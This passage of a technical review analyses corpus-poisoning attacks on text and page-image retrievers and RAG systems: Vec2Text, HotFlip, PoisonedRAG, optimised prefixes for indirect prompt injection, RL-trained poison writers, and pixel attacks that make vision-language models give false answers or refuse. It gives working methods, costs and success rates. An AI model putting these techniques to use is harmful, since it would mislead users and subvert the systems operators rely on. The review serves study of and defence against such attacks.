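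GTR-base embeddings may also be unusually easy to invert. Vec2Text reconstructed 90% of short held-out passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, but only 43% from those of a DPR model that the same team trained. A follow-up paper, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?* (Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon, 2024), concludes that the threat can be serious "under certain conditions".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, repeated the attack on GTR-base with 50 passages and four datasets. Success@20 was 4.3% on NQ, 11.9% on FiQA, 26.5% on SCIDOCS and 38.7% on NFCorpus, a small biomedical collection. The SCIDOCS figure is inflated because that dataset has no training queries, so the researchers had to optimise on the test queries. Passages made for one dataset almost never worked on another, but they transferred slightly between retrievers. When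 ANCE replaced GTR-base, success@20 on NFCorpus was 9.2%, compared with 0.0% for HotFlip.

The same researchers propose DIGA, which needs no trained decoder. It starts with random passages that favour rare, informative words and embeds each one to see how close it is to the average query. Over many rounds, it keeps the best passages, swaps their second halves and replaces some of their less informative tokens. This works because retrievers are more sensitive to which tokens a passage contains than to their order. DIGA's success@20 with 50 passages was 5.2% on NQ and 44.3% on NFCorpus, slightly better than Vec2Text and well below HotFlip's 9.6% and 71.2%.

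### Altering a document in embedding space

Li and Lupart assume that the attacker has the weights but no queries. The attacker takes a seed document and makes a version that the retriever places near the original but is useless to a reader. This version should then rank wherever the original ranks.

The attack uses two models. The reconstruction model turns embeddings back into text. Unlike Vec2Text, it receives a separate vector for every token in the document, which makes the task much easier. It recovered 98–99% of tokens in a collection it had not been trained on. The attacker trains it once for each retriever.

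The perturbation model is a small network that shifts these token vectors, and the attacker trains a new one for every seed document. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, \lambda)$$

The first term is the mean squared distance between the shifted vectors and the originals, so reducing it keeps the new document near the old one. $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures how improbable the original tokens are in the reconstruction model's output, and because it has a minus sign, training makes them less likely. The cap $\lambda$, normally 5, stops this term from growing without limit and overwhelming the first one. After training, the reconstruction model converts the shifted vectors into the adversarial document.

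Because vectors can change by any amount, the attacker can follow the gradient directly and alter every position at once, instead of testing individual token swaps as HotFlip does. However, the attacker computes the loss on the shifted vectors, while the retriever indexes the decoded text, whose embedding may be further from the original than the loss indicates.

In the main experiment, the researchers sampled up to 100 queries from each dataset, altered the top-ranked document for each query, and inserted the altered version alongside the original. The attacker does not see the query but gets its top-ranked document, so each attack still targets one ranking. The table gives success rates in percent against the SimLM retriever. TREC DL 19 and 20 are sets of queries for the MS MARCO collection, and Touché-2020 is a collection of arguments.

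| Dataset | Success@10, HotFlip | Success@10, new attack | Success@50, HotFlip | Success@50, new attack | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 68.2 | 43.4 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 6,033 | 189 |
| TREC DL 20 | 61.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 6,391 | 166 |
| NQ | 77.3 | 49.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 8,022 | 231 |
| Quora | 52.7 | 32.0 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 59,469 | 462 |
| FiQA | 58.0 | 37.0 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 6,072 | 159 |
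| Touché-2020 | 44.9 | 42.2 | 54.4 | 63.3 | 14,038 | 522 |

Li and Lupart describe the two attacks as comparable in effectiveness. That is fair for the top 50, but HotFlip does better in the top ten on every dataset, often by 20 points or more. The new attack took about two minutes per document, four times faster than HotFlip on average, and its text has far lower perplexity. The text is still nonsense, and three experts who judged 30 of the documents said 90% did not answer the query.

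The researchers also tried the attack without a target ranking. They grouped the collection with *k*-means, altered the document closest to the centre of each group, and tested the altered documents on all the queries in the dataset. In this form of corpus poisoning, which is aimed at many queries, the new attack performed about as well as HotFlip.

The evidence that these documents transfer to other models is weaker. The transfer test counted an attack as successful if the adversarial document outranked the lowest-ranked relevant document. This is an easy test to pass, because queries in TREC DL 19 have about 95 relevant documents on average. By the same measure, adding random noise to the vectors succeeded 73.5% of the time against SimLM itself, though those documents reached the top ten for only 2.3% of queries. The documents that transferred best were those with 30% of their tokens replaced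 at random, presumably because the other 70% was still about the right subject.

### Joining the question to a false answer

An attacker who knows the exact question does not need optimisation. In the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues, the attacker can get a poisoned text retrieved by placing the question itself in front of a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can use gradients to improve the first part, but Zou and colleagues report that repeating the question worked about as well.

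Poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) compared HotFlip-optimised documents with fluent ones that combined the query's wording with a planted claim. The fluent documents captured the search results equally well and had about the same perplexity as genuine documents, so a perplexity filter would not stop an attacker who knows the query.

Each poisoned text targets one question, so the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported with five texts per question does not measure how many unseen questions those texts would affect. The result also depends on the number of texts. In a harder test on NQ, with one poisoned document per question and LLaMA-2-7B as the model, the method produced the false answer 58% of the time (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*).

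### An optimised prefix for one query

Chang and colleagues study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document so that a language model follows them after retrieval. These instructions are usually unrelated to the user's question. On its own, the researchers' malicious text did not reach the top five results for any query they tested. Adding the question in front of the text worked poorly on some collections, probably because the unrelated instructions move the document's vector away from the query's.

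Their solution is to search for a better prefix, using only the API. The attacker fixes the malicious text and looks for about ten tokens to put in front of it that bring the whole document as close as possible to one query. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples random candidates and makes the features of the best ones more likely in the next round:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each of the ten positions.
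2. Sample 5,000 prefixes from these probabilities.
3. Add each prefix to the malicious text, embed the result, and compute its cosine similarity to the query.
4. Keep the best 20% of the prefixes and move the probabilities towards the tokens they contain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 rounds in all and use the best prefix.

At position $i$, the probability of token $v$ changes to

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{old}}(v) + \alpha\,\hat{p}_i(v)$$

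where $\hat{p}_i(v)$ is the share of the best prefixes that have $v$ at that position and $\alpha$ is 0.55. If a token had a probability of 2% and occurs in 10% of the best prefixes, its new probability is 0.45 × 2% + 0.55 × 10% = 6.4%. After a few such rounds, useful tokens dominate. The method treats the positions as independent, which is a reasonable simplification if the retriever is not very sensitive to word order.

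A full search for one question embeds 150,000 texts, which costs $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's text-embedding-v4. An attacker could therefore target a thousand known questions for a few hundred dollars, but each question would need its own document.

The researchers tested 100 queries from each of 11 datasets, with one malicious document per query. On seven datasets, prefixes of five to ten tokens put the document in the top five almost every time. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. On ArguAna, using the query's own text as the prefix succeeded only about 20% of the time. The prefixes compared were the same length, and ArguAna's queries average 193 words, so the prefix could hold only a small part of the query.

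The optimised prefix has less of an advantage when the malicious text is already about the question. When that text contained false information instead of instructions, the prefix matched PoisonedRAG's 58% on NQ with only two tokens.

The size of the collection had no visible effect on success, but attacks failed more often when the top genuine documents were more similar to the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

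The study covers 11 datasets and eight embedding models. Its main results are for gte-modernbert-base, a public model with 139 million parameters, and it compares all eight models only on FiQA. The attack worked there against every model, including the proprietary ones and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model had resisted HotFlip well in the tests in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, but those tests measured attacks on many unseen queries.

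Some of these prefixes also worked on models they were not made for. Prefixes optimised on OpenAI's model put the document in the top five 74% of the time on average across the eight models, and more than 60% of the time on every model except Contriever. Prefixes optimised on the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker still needs a good guess about which model the target uses.

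OpenAI's model also behaved differently when the researchers scattered the prefix tokens at random through the malicious text, which would make them harder to spot. Five models still retrieved the document more than 80% of the time, but with OpenAI's model the rate fell to 6%. This sensitivity to position protects only against an attacker who does not adapt. When the researchers optimised the tokens for the end of the text instead of moving them there afterwards, the attack succeeded 60% of the time.

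Chang and colleagues also ran the attack with photographs as queries and a collection of texts as the documents. They used MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and OpenCLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text that map both into the same vector space. A few optimised tokens were enough to get the malicious text retrieved almost every time. The attack still works because it only has to move a text's vector towards the query's vector, whether that vector came from words or pixels. The weakness therefore lies partly in the shared embedding space and not only in how text retrievers process language. However, the poisoned documents were still text. A page-image retriever uses text queries to search image documents, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could poison one.

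### Training a model to write the poison

The single-question attacks described so far assume that the user will type the question exactly as the attacker expects. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, and its attacker cannot query the target system. It trains a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write a short poisoned text for any given question and false answer.

No one has a set of ideal poisoned texts to train on, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several texts for each question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score is

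$$R = R_{\text{ret}} + R_{\text{gen}} + R_{\text{lex}} + R_{\text{ppl}}$$

- $R_{\text{ret}}$ rewards similarity to the question, measured by shared words and by the average cosine similarity under three public embedding models.
- $R_{\text{gen}}$ is 1 if a stand-in language model gives the false answer after reading the text, and 0 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{lex}}$ repeats both of these tests with reworded versions of the question.
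- $R_{\text{ppl}}$ penalises high perplexity.

Training also splits each text at a random point and scores the better half, to prepare for systems that cut documents into chunks.

Each Confundo text targets one question and its paraphrases. On questions about Harry Potter, with one poisoned text of about 31 words per question, a RAG system using Llama3-8B gave the false answer 88% of the time. The best competing attack, AuthChain, succeeded 54% of the time with texts almost four times as long. When the researchers reworded the questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while those of the competing attacks fell by 40–50%.

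The main test was not entirely black-box, because the target system's retriever was one of the three embedding models used in training. But retrievers not used in training, including BM25 and a hybrid system, still returned the poisoned texts almost every time. Changing the language model that wrote the answers also made little difference, with success rates between 86% and 92% for models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

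The attacker doesn't have to retrain the generator for every question. On news questions, success fell from 83% for questions used in training to 74% for new ones. A generator trained only on Harry Potter questions did slightly better on those new questions, at 78%, so it seems to have learned a general way of writing attack texts.

That way of writing is repetitive. In one published example, the false answer appears in each of the text's three short sentences. Confundo's texts had an average perplexity of 13.1, lower than the 23.4 of the Harry Potter dataset itself. Repetition probably explains part of this, since a language model can easily predict words it has just read. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss these texts, though a human reader might find them odd.

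The same method can make a system give one-sided or irrelevant answers. On controversial questions, Confundo raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60% with Qwen3-8B as the answering model. Hu and colleagues also suggest that website owners could use it to stop others from scraping their pages for RAG systems. They built a homepage for an invented academic and placed poisoned text in its HTML source, styled to be invisible to visitors. A RAG system that used the scraped source could answer only 2 of the 40 questions it had answered correctly from the unprotected page.

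## Pixel attacks on page-image retrievers

An attacker who adds a page to a page-image retriever's collection can change every pixel the model receives for that page. Zhuang and colleagues describe their 2025 study of pixel poisoning as the first to attack such retrievers. They optimised page images against two publicly downloadable models, a two-billion-parameter version of DSE built on Qwen2 and version 1.2 of ColPali. The results depend heavily on how many queries a single image is meant to be retrieved for, and they differ between the two retrievers.

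### Why gradients reach pixels

In a text retriever, the gradient stops at the embedding lookup because token IDs are arbitrary positions in a list. An attacker can't change a token slightly by moving to the next ID, so HotFlip has to test its replacements.

Instead of using a lookup like this, a page-image retriever scales the colour values, cuts the image into patches and multiplies each patch by a matrix of weights. The output of each step changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each colour value.

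Suppose $g$ is the gradient of the score and $\delta$ is a small change to the image. The score then changes by about $g^\top \delta$. If no colour value may move by more than $\alpha$, the best choice is to move each one by exactly $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \alpha} g^\top \delta = \alpha \sum_j |g_j|$$

The sum has one term for every colour value in the image. A 1344 × 1344 image with three colour values per pixel gives about 5.4 million terms, so changes too small to matter individually can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this idea in 2015 to fool image classifiers with what they called the fast gradient sign method.

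The pixel attack isn't much faster overall than the text attack, even though each pixel step can change the whole page with one forward and one backward pass through the model. In Zhong and colleagues' text attack, each step scored 100 trial passages to replace one token. Optimising one image took 3,000 steps, or about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on an H100 graphics processor, while Li and colleagues' improved HotFlip code takes about 15 minutes per passage.

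### Direct optimisation

The simplest of the three methods changes the page itself. It starts from a seed document $x_0$, which is an ordinary page image, and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Clip}\left[x_i - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_i, Q)\right)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of target queries and $L$ is the loss. Zhuang and colleagues don't give a formula for the loss, but they say they aim to maximise similarity to the queries, so $L$ is presumably the negative of the average similarity. Clip keeps every colour value between 0 and 255. The published rule also divides the gradient by its length before taking the sign, which has no effect because dividing by a positive number doesn't change signs.

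To preserve more of the page, the attacker can keep only the largest entries of the gradient, with a setting $p$ that fixes the share kept. The attack sets the other entries to zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, those colour values don't change in that step.

The table works through one step for four colour values, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Current value | Gradient of the loss | New value, $p$ = 100% | New value, $p$ = 50% |
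|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | −0.0040 | 255 | 255 |
| 120 | +0.0030 | 119 | 119 |
| 30 | −0.0010 | 31 | 30 |
| 200 | +0.0005 | 199 | 200 |

The first value should increase but is already at its maximum. With $p$ = 100%, the other three changes should lower the loss by about 0.0045. With $p$ = 50%, only the first two values are eligible to change, and the loss should fall by 0.0030, two thirds as much.

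The setting $p$ is the share of colour values that the attack changes at each step, not the total share of the page that it alters. The attack selects the largest entries again at every step, so different parts of the page can change at different times. Over 3,000 steps at $p$ = 1%, it makes 30 times as many individual changes as there are colour values. The altered share of the page could be anywhere from 1% to nearly all.

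The attack also has no perturbation budget for each pixel. Many studies of adversarial images let each colour value move only a few levels from its original, so that people can't see the change, but here it can move anywhere between 0 and 255. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks along a cosine curve, so if it falls to zero by the end, a single value could move about 1,500 levels in total. In the published example of a Wikipedia page, the alteration is visible even at $p$ = 10%, though the page is easier to read than at 100%.

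### Noise optimisation

The second method leaves the original page $x$ fixed and learns a separate noise image $n$ to add to it. The noise starts at zero and follows the update

$$n_{i+1} = \text{Clip}\left[n_i - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_n L(x + n_i, Q)\right)\right]$$

The adversarial page image is $x + n$. Both published versions of the paper have a plus sign before $\alpha$ in this rule. If $L$ means the same as before, that would raise the loss instead of lowering it, so the rule here uses a minus sign, as in the first method.

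Zhuang and colleagues report that noise optimisation produces the least noticeable distortion. It makes the page look blurry, which a reader might attribute to a slow connection. Direct optimisation tends to leave conspicuous patches of noise.

The formulas don't make clear why the two methods should differ. The gradient with respect to the noise is the same as the gradient with respect to the image at $x + n_i$, so both methods take the same step from the same image and differ only in what they clip. If the clip keeps the noise between 0 and 255, the noise can only brighten the page, which would restrict the attack considerably. The paper doesn't specify whether the clip works this way.

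### Optimising a margin

The third method shrinks the page, places it on a white background of the original size, and optimises only the border. Let $M$ be 1 where the page sits and 0 in the margin, let $P(x_s)$ be the shrunken page in position, and let $W$ be a white image. The starting image is

$$x_0 = W \odot (1 - M) + P(x_s) \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The update is the same as in direct optimisation, except that the attack multiplies the gradient by $1 - M$, so the page itself never changes. (The paper's printed definitions of the margin contradict its description, which these formulas follow.)

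A setting $a$ controls the size of the margin. The interpretation that best fits the paper's description is that $a$ is the share of the width and height given to the margin. At $a$ = 20%, the page would then keep 80% of its width and height, and the margin would cover 36% of the image. At $a$ = 3%, the margin would cover about 6%.

This method suits a seller who wants customers to read the page, because it keeps all of the original content and only shrinks it slightly. A wide border of coloured noise is obvious, but the narrowest border tested was one pixel wide.

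### Ten known queries

The easiest test started with 10 queries from Wiki-SS-NQ, which pairs NQ questions with about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT wrote nine similar queries for each, making 10 groups of 10. The attack optimised an image for each group separately.

To start from unpromising seed documents, the researchers ran all the test queries through DSE, merged the rankings into one, and took the 100 lowest-ranked pages. They then attacked both DSE and ColPali with every combination of 10 query groups, 100 seed pages and three methods. In all 3,000 attempts on each retriever, the adversarial page image ranked first for all ten queries in its group.

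Those attempts used the whole gradient or a 20% margin. With a less visible attack, both retrievers still returned the image in the top five for every query when $p$ was between 0.5% and 1%, or when the margin was 3%. The researchers ran this second test on only one seed page, Donald Trump's Wikipedia article. They argue that the result should hold for other pages because the seed made no difference in the main test. That argument is weak because every attempt in the main test succeeded, so the test could not show whether some seeds are harder to attack than others. The choice of seed might matter more when the attacker can change less of the page.

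The attacker in this test also knew the exact wording of all ten queries. The researchers did not test other queries on the same topic, so despite the perfect score, we don't know whether the image would rank for a customer who phrases the search differently.

### Thousands of unseen queries

To attack search in general, the researchers optimised each image on the roughly 30,000 training queries of Wiki-SS-NQ and tested it on 3,610 other queries. They inserted one image at a time and averaged the results over the same 100 seed pages. The table shows success rates in percent, with $p$ = 100% for the first two methods and $a$ = 20% for the margin.

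| Retriever | Method | Success@1 | Success@5 | Success@10 | Success@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | Direct | 11.8 | 32.4 | 41.9 | 70.0 |
| DSE | Noise | 11.4 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| DSE | Margin | 10.8 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 68.0 |
| ColPali | Direct | 10.3 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 52.0 |
| ColPali | Noise | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 27.9 |
| ColPali | Margin | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 28.3 |

One adversarial image in a corpus of 1.2 million reached the top ten for about 1,500 of the 3,610 questions on DSE and about 950 on ColPali. Zhuang and colleagues reported these figures in both their January 2025 preprint and the version they presented at the SIGIR conference that July.

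On DSE, the choice of method hardly matters. An attacker who can only draw on the border does almost as well as one who can repaint the whole page. The seed page matters even less, as success@10 for direct optimisation had a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points across the 100 pages. I suspect all three methods are close to the best a single vector can do against such varied questions. If so, an attacker would gain little from more pixels or more steps, and would need to insert more images to hit more queries.

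Direct optimisation works far better than the other two attacks on ColPali. The margin result is easy to explain because ColPali keeps a vector for each patch, and most patches show the untouched page. The noise result is harder to explain because the update rule is so similar to that of direct optimisation. The cause is probably the clipping or some other detail of the code, so the 8.9% may reflect this implementation more than the effect of adding noise in general.

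None of the methods achieved high success on unseen queries while keeping the page close to the original, so a seller would have to choose between a presentable page and one that ranks for every query. Zhuang and colleagues point out that sellers rarely want the latter. They judged presentability by looking at examples, without measuring fidelity numerically or testing the pages with readers.

They also tried inserting 10 and 100 images. As in the text attacks, they grouped the training queries with *k*-means and optimised one image per group. Success rose for every method on both retrievers. However, they formed the groups from DSE's query vectors even when the target was ColPali. Queries that are close together for DSE may not be for ColPali, so this may have weakened the attack on ColPali.

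### Other collections

In the hardest test, the attacker used images optimised on Wikipedia questions to attack ViDoRe, a benchmark of ten page-image collections with different subjects and two languages. The attacker knew neither the pages nor the queries. The table gives success@5 in percent for direct optimisation.

| Collection | DSE, 1 image | DSE, 100 images | ColPali, 1 image | ColPali, 100 images |
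|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 69.2 | 89.4 | 20.2 | 52.3 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 52.8 | 85.2 | 36.6 | 68.8 |
| ArxivQA (scientific figures) | 2.6 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| TabFQuAD (French tables) | 2.5 | 27.9 | 15.4 | 39.6 |
| TAT-DQA (financial reports) | 0.06 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Shift Project (French reports) | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.0 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
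| Energy | 6.0 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 38.0 |
| Government | 7.0 | 42.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 |
| Health | 3.0 | 42.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 |

With DSE, one image reached the top five for more than two thirds of the DocVQA questions but for only about one in 1,700 of the TAT-DQA questions. An average over the ten collections would hide this difference. The last five rows contain only whole percentages, which suggests about 100 queries in each. A gap of two or three points there would be about two or three queries.

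Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the attack fails on collections that differ too much from Wikipedia, such as Shift Project, whose pages and queries are in French. Language can't be the whole explanation, because TabFQuAD is also French, and 100 images reached the top five for 28% of its queries on DSE and 40% on ColPali. TAT-DQA is in English, and on DSE it resisted the attack at least as well as Shift Project did.

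Another possible explanation is that genuine pages match the questions less well in some collections. People wrote the DocVQA questions while looking at a particular document, so many are too vague to identify the right page in a search. If no genuine page matches a question well, an adversarial page image with a moderate score can outrank them all. The study did not test this explanation. If it is correct, DocVQA's 69% is partly due to questions unlike those people type into a search engine.

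The choice of method made little difference on DSE here too. On ColPali, the margin method with one image reached 11.5% on DocVQA and 21.1% on InfoVQA, compared with 20.2% and 36.6% for direct optimisation. The ViDoRe experiments all started from a single seed page to limit the amount of computation.

### The difference between DSE and ColPali

In the Wikipedia tests, ColPali was easier to attack than DSE when the attacker had ten known queries, but harder when the attack had to work on thousands of unseen queries. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that ColPali is generally less susceptible and attribute this to its more complex scoring.

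The evidence for the first half of this reversal is thin. Both retrievers failed completely in the main test, and ColPali looked weaker only on the one seed page, with very small values of $p$ and $a$. But late interaction is a reason to expect it. Suppose two target queries have one vector each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best genuine page for each scores 0.9. A retriever like DSE gives the adversarial image a single vector. The best compromise of length 1 is about (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 on both queries and ranks below the genuine pages. Under MaxSim, one patch can have the vector (1, 0) and another (0, 1), so the image scores 1.0 on both queries and ranks first. With a handful of queries, the attacker has enough patches to match nearly every query vector.

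With 30,000 queries there are far more query vectors than patches, so the patches can't match them all closely either. MaxSim also helps the genuine pages, because a page about a particular person or place can match that part of the query very closely.

The attack may also be harder to optimise on ColPali. MaxSim counts only the best-matching patch for each query vector, so at each step the gradient comes only through the patches that currently match best. Zhong and colleagues offered a similar explanation for ColBERT's resistance to HotFlip. Success also varied much more with the method and the seed page on ColPali than on DSE, as we would expect if the search sometimes stops short of the best image. If so, a better search might considerably exceed 26.4%, just as later text attacks improved on HotFlip.

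On unseen queries, ColPali and DSE are almost equal at rank 1, at 10.3% and 11.8%, and ColPali's advantage appears only further down the list. On ViDoRe with one image, ColPali was more exposed than DSE on six of the ten collections. With 100 images, DSE was more exposed on seven, though in that test the attack on ColPali used query groups made for DSE.

DSE's higher figures may also matter less than they did in 2025, because many of the best page-image retrievers now use late interaction. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, counts 18 late-interaction models among the top 20 on the public ViDoRe-v3 leaderboard as of 25 August 2026, with the best single-vector model in 14th place. Single-vector models remain attractive for large collections because late interaction needs about 10 MB to store a 50-page document, according to the survey. ColPali v1.2 is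 an old model, and its results may not carry over to its successors.

### Getting the image into the index

All three methods need the retriever's weights. The experiments also assume that the optimised pixels reach the retriever unchanged. In practice, an attacker supplies a file or a web page, and the operator's software changes the pixels when it renders the page at its own resolution, and may change them again by compressing the result. Zhuang and colleagues did not test rescaling or compression.

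*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a related attack on general image retrieval that scatters coloured dots over an almost blank picture, changing less than 1% of the colour values. The attack works on the exact model and file it was made for, but it easily stops working if the image is compressed, cropped, blurred or resized.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found a more persistent effect when it tested figures altered to make a vision-language model give a scientific paper a better review. Resizing and JPEG compression together reduced the average gain in the review score from 12.2 to 8.9 points for one attack and from 13.6 to 9.9 for another, leaving about 73% of the effect in each case. That task involves no ranking, however, and in retrieval an adversarial page image that loses a quarter of its advantage could drop out of the top ten.

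An attacker who knows the operator's software could include rescaling in the optimisation, because rescaling is a smooth operation. This is untested on page-image retrievers.

The researchers didn't test any defences either. They say gradient shaping, which limits the influence of individual training examples, might help. But corpus poisoning doesn't alter the training data, so gradient shaping seems unlikely to stop these attacks directly.

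### Attacks without the weights

Zhuang and colleagues named black-box attacks on page-image retrievers as future work. As of October 2026, no published black-box attack on these retrievers appears to have retrieval as its only goal. The closest later study, *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), optimises page images both to be retrieved and to steer the generated answer. Its images did not transfer directly from one retriever to another.

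Black-box attacks exist for natural images such as photographs. The coloured-dot attack needs no gradients, and it succeeded against OpenCLIP and DINOv3, an image encoder. An attacker with access to an API that returns image embeddings might be able to attack page images in a similar way. But the dots barely transferred between the two models, or even between versions of CLIP that cut images into patches of different sizes, so attackers would still have to optimise against the retriever they are targeting.

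*Vis-Poison* (2026) avoids the transfer problem by not optimising for any retriever. It edits a detail, such as a colour or a sign, in a photograph that already answers a question, so that the picture supports a false answer. In collections of 30,000 photographs, three retrievers returned the edited pictures for 67% to 88% of questions. The pictures rank well because they are still relevant to the question, so this method can't lift an unrelated picture into the results. Someone could similarly change a number in a table on a genuine page, and a page-image retriever would probably rank the edited page about where it ranked the original.

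## Page images that also control the generated answer

Zhuang and colleagues designed their pixel attacks only to get a page retrieved. In a RAG system, an attacker may also want to control the answer that the vision-language model (VLM) generates from the page. *One Pic is All it Takes* describes an attack that optimises a single page image against the retriever and the VLM together.

### Two losses for one image

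The attacker needs both models' weights and a set of sample queries with their correct answers. Some of these are the target queries $Q^+$, and the rest form $Q^-$. For an image $I$, the retrieval loss is

$$L_R = \sum_{q \in Q^-} S(q, I) - \sum_{q \in Q^+} S(q, I)$$

where $S$ is the retriever's score, which is MaxSim for ColPali and cosine similarity for the other retrievers. Lowering this loss brings the image closer to the target queries and pushes it away from the others, where it might attract attention.

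The generation loss is

$$L_G = \sum_{q \in Q^+} \text{CE}\big(G(q, C \cup I),\, a_q^+\big) + \sum_{q \in Q^-} \text{CE}\big(G(q, C \cup I),\, a_q^-\big)$$

Here $G$ is the VLM, $a_q^+$ is the answer the attacker wants and $a_q^-$ is the correct answer. CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the VLM gives the desired answer a higher probability. $C$ is a random set of other pages that stands in for the rest of the search results. Most experiments passed only the top result to the VLM, so $C$ was empty.

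The attack minimises $2L_R + L_G$ by projected gradient descent:

$$I_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{[I_0 - \epsilon,\; I_0 + \epsilon]}\left[I_t - \eta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_I (2L_R + L_G)\right)\right]$$

This is the sign step of Zhuang and colleagues with a perturbation budget added. The clip keeps every colour value within $\epsilon$ = 8/255 of its value in the seed document $I_0$, about 3% of the range, so the page looks almost unchanged. (The rule printed in the paper adds the step instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss. It also clips each step instead of the total change, which would have no effect because no step is large enough to be clipped.) At the initial step size, a colour value can reach its limit in about 10 of the 250 steps, so the budget does constrain the attack.

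The gradients of the two losses can also have opposite signs for the same pixel. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +0.003 for the retrieval loss and −0.004 for the generation loss. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.003 − 0.004 = +0.002, so the attack lowers the value. This helps retrieval but makes the attacker's answer slightly less likely.

A targeted attack has one or a few target queries and aims to spread false information on a subject. In a universal attack, every query is a target, so the sums over $Q^-$ disappear. The universal image makes the VLM refuse to answer, with the fixed reply "I will not reply to you!"

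### One image for every question

The researchers attacked the retrievers CLIP, GME and ColPali v1.3, pairing each with three small VLMs of up to 3.75 billion parameters. CLIP is a general model for matching images with text and was not trained for document search. GME has 2.2 billion parameters, and its training included page images. CLIP and GME each produce one vector per page.

The first collection contained 1,000 pages and 100 queries about artificial intelligence. The second had 1,538 pages and 52 queries about restaurant companies' environmental and social reports. The universal attack used 80% of the queries for optimisation, which left only 20 test queries in the first collection and about 11 in the second. The researchers repeated each attack from five seed documents.

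The table gives percentages of test queries. The ranges cover the three VLMs, since each needed its own images.

| Retriever | Correct page first before the attack, AI pages | Adversarial image first, AI pages | Adversarial image in top 5, AI pages | Adversarial image first, company reports | Adversarial image in top 5, company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21 | 90–98 | 99–100 | 71–73 | 96–98 |
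| GME | 58 | 0 | 13–19 | 0 | 9–13 |
| ColPali | 67 | 0 | 5–6 | 4–5 | 5–7 |

CLIP almost always ranked the adversarial page image first in the AI collection, and GME and ColPali never did. On the company reports, ColPali ranked it first 4–5% of the time, but that is only two or three successes among about 55 combinations of image and query. The zero rates are also imprecise, because five images and 20 queries make 100 combinations, and a true success rate of 1% could easily produce no successes.

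The researchers also gave the VLM the adversarial image directly, whether or not the retriever had returned it. They used a text embedding model to score how similar the VLM's answer was to the attacker's, with identical answers scoring 1. On the AI queries, the average similarity was 0.96–1.00 for images made for CLIP or GME and 0.44–0.97 for those made for ColPali. A 3% change per colour value can therefore make a small VLM refuse nearly every question, and getting the image retrieved is harder than controlling the answer.

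With SmolVLM, one of the three VLMs, the researchers also measured answers when the retriever did its own ranking. The similarity was 0.93 with CLIP and 0.00 with GME, as the retrieval results would predict. The published figure for ColPali is 0.98, which is hard to reconcile with ColPali never ranking the image first. This figure may be a mistake, since it is almost the same as the 0.99 for images given directly to the VLM.

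### Images for known questions

Targeted attacks do much better against GME and ColPali. The first version targeted one query, with a false answer written by GPT-4o. The second targeted a query and its four nearest neighbours, with the refusal as the answer to all five. The third targeted two unrelated queries, each with its own false answer. For the AI collection, the table gives the percentage of target queries for which the image ranked first, with the top-5 figure in brackets.

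| Retriever | One query | Five related queries | Two unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 (100) | 80–88 (80–92) | 100 (100) |
| GME | 60–80 (100) | 20–24 (56–68) | 40–50 (60–70) |
| ColPali | 40–60 (80–100) | 12–20 (56–72) | 50–60 (70–80) |

Each one-query figure comes from five images, so 60% means three images. On the company reports, the one-query attack images ranked first every time on all three retrievers. None of the targeted images appeared for unrelated queries.

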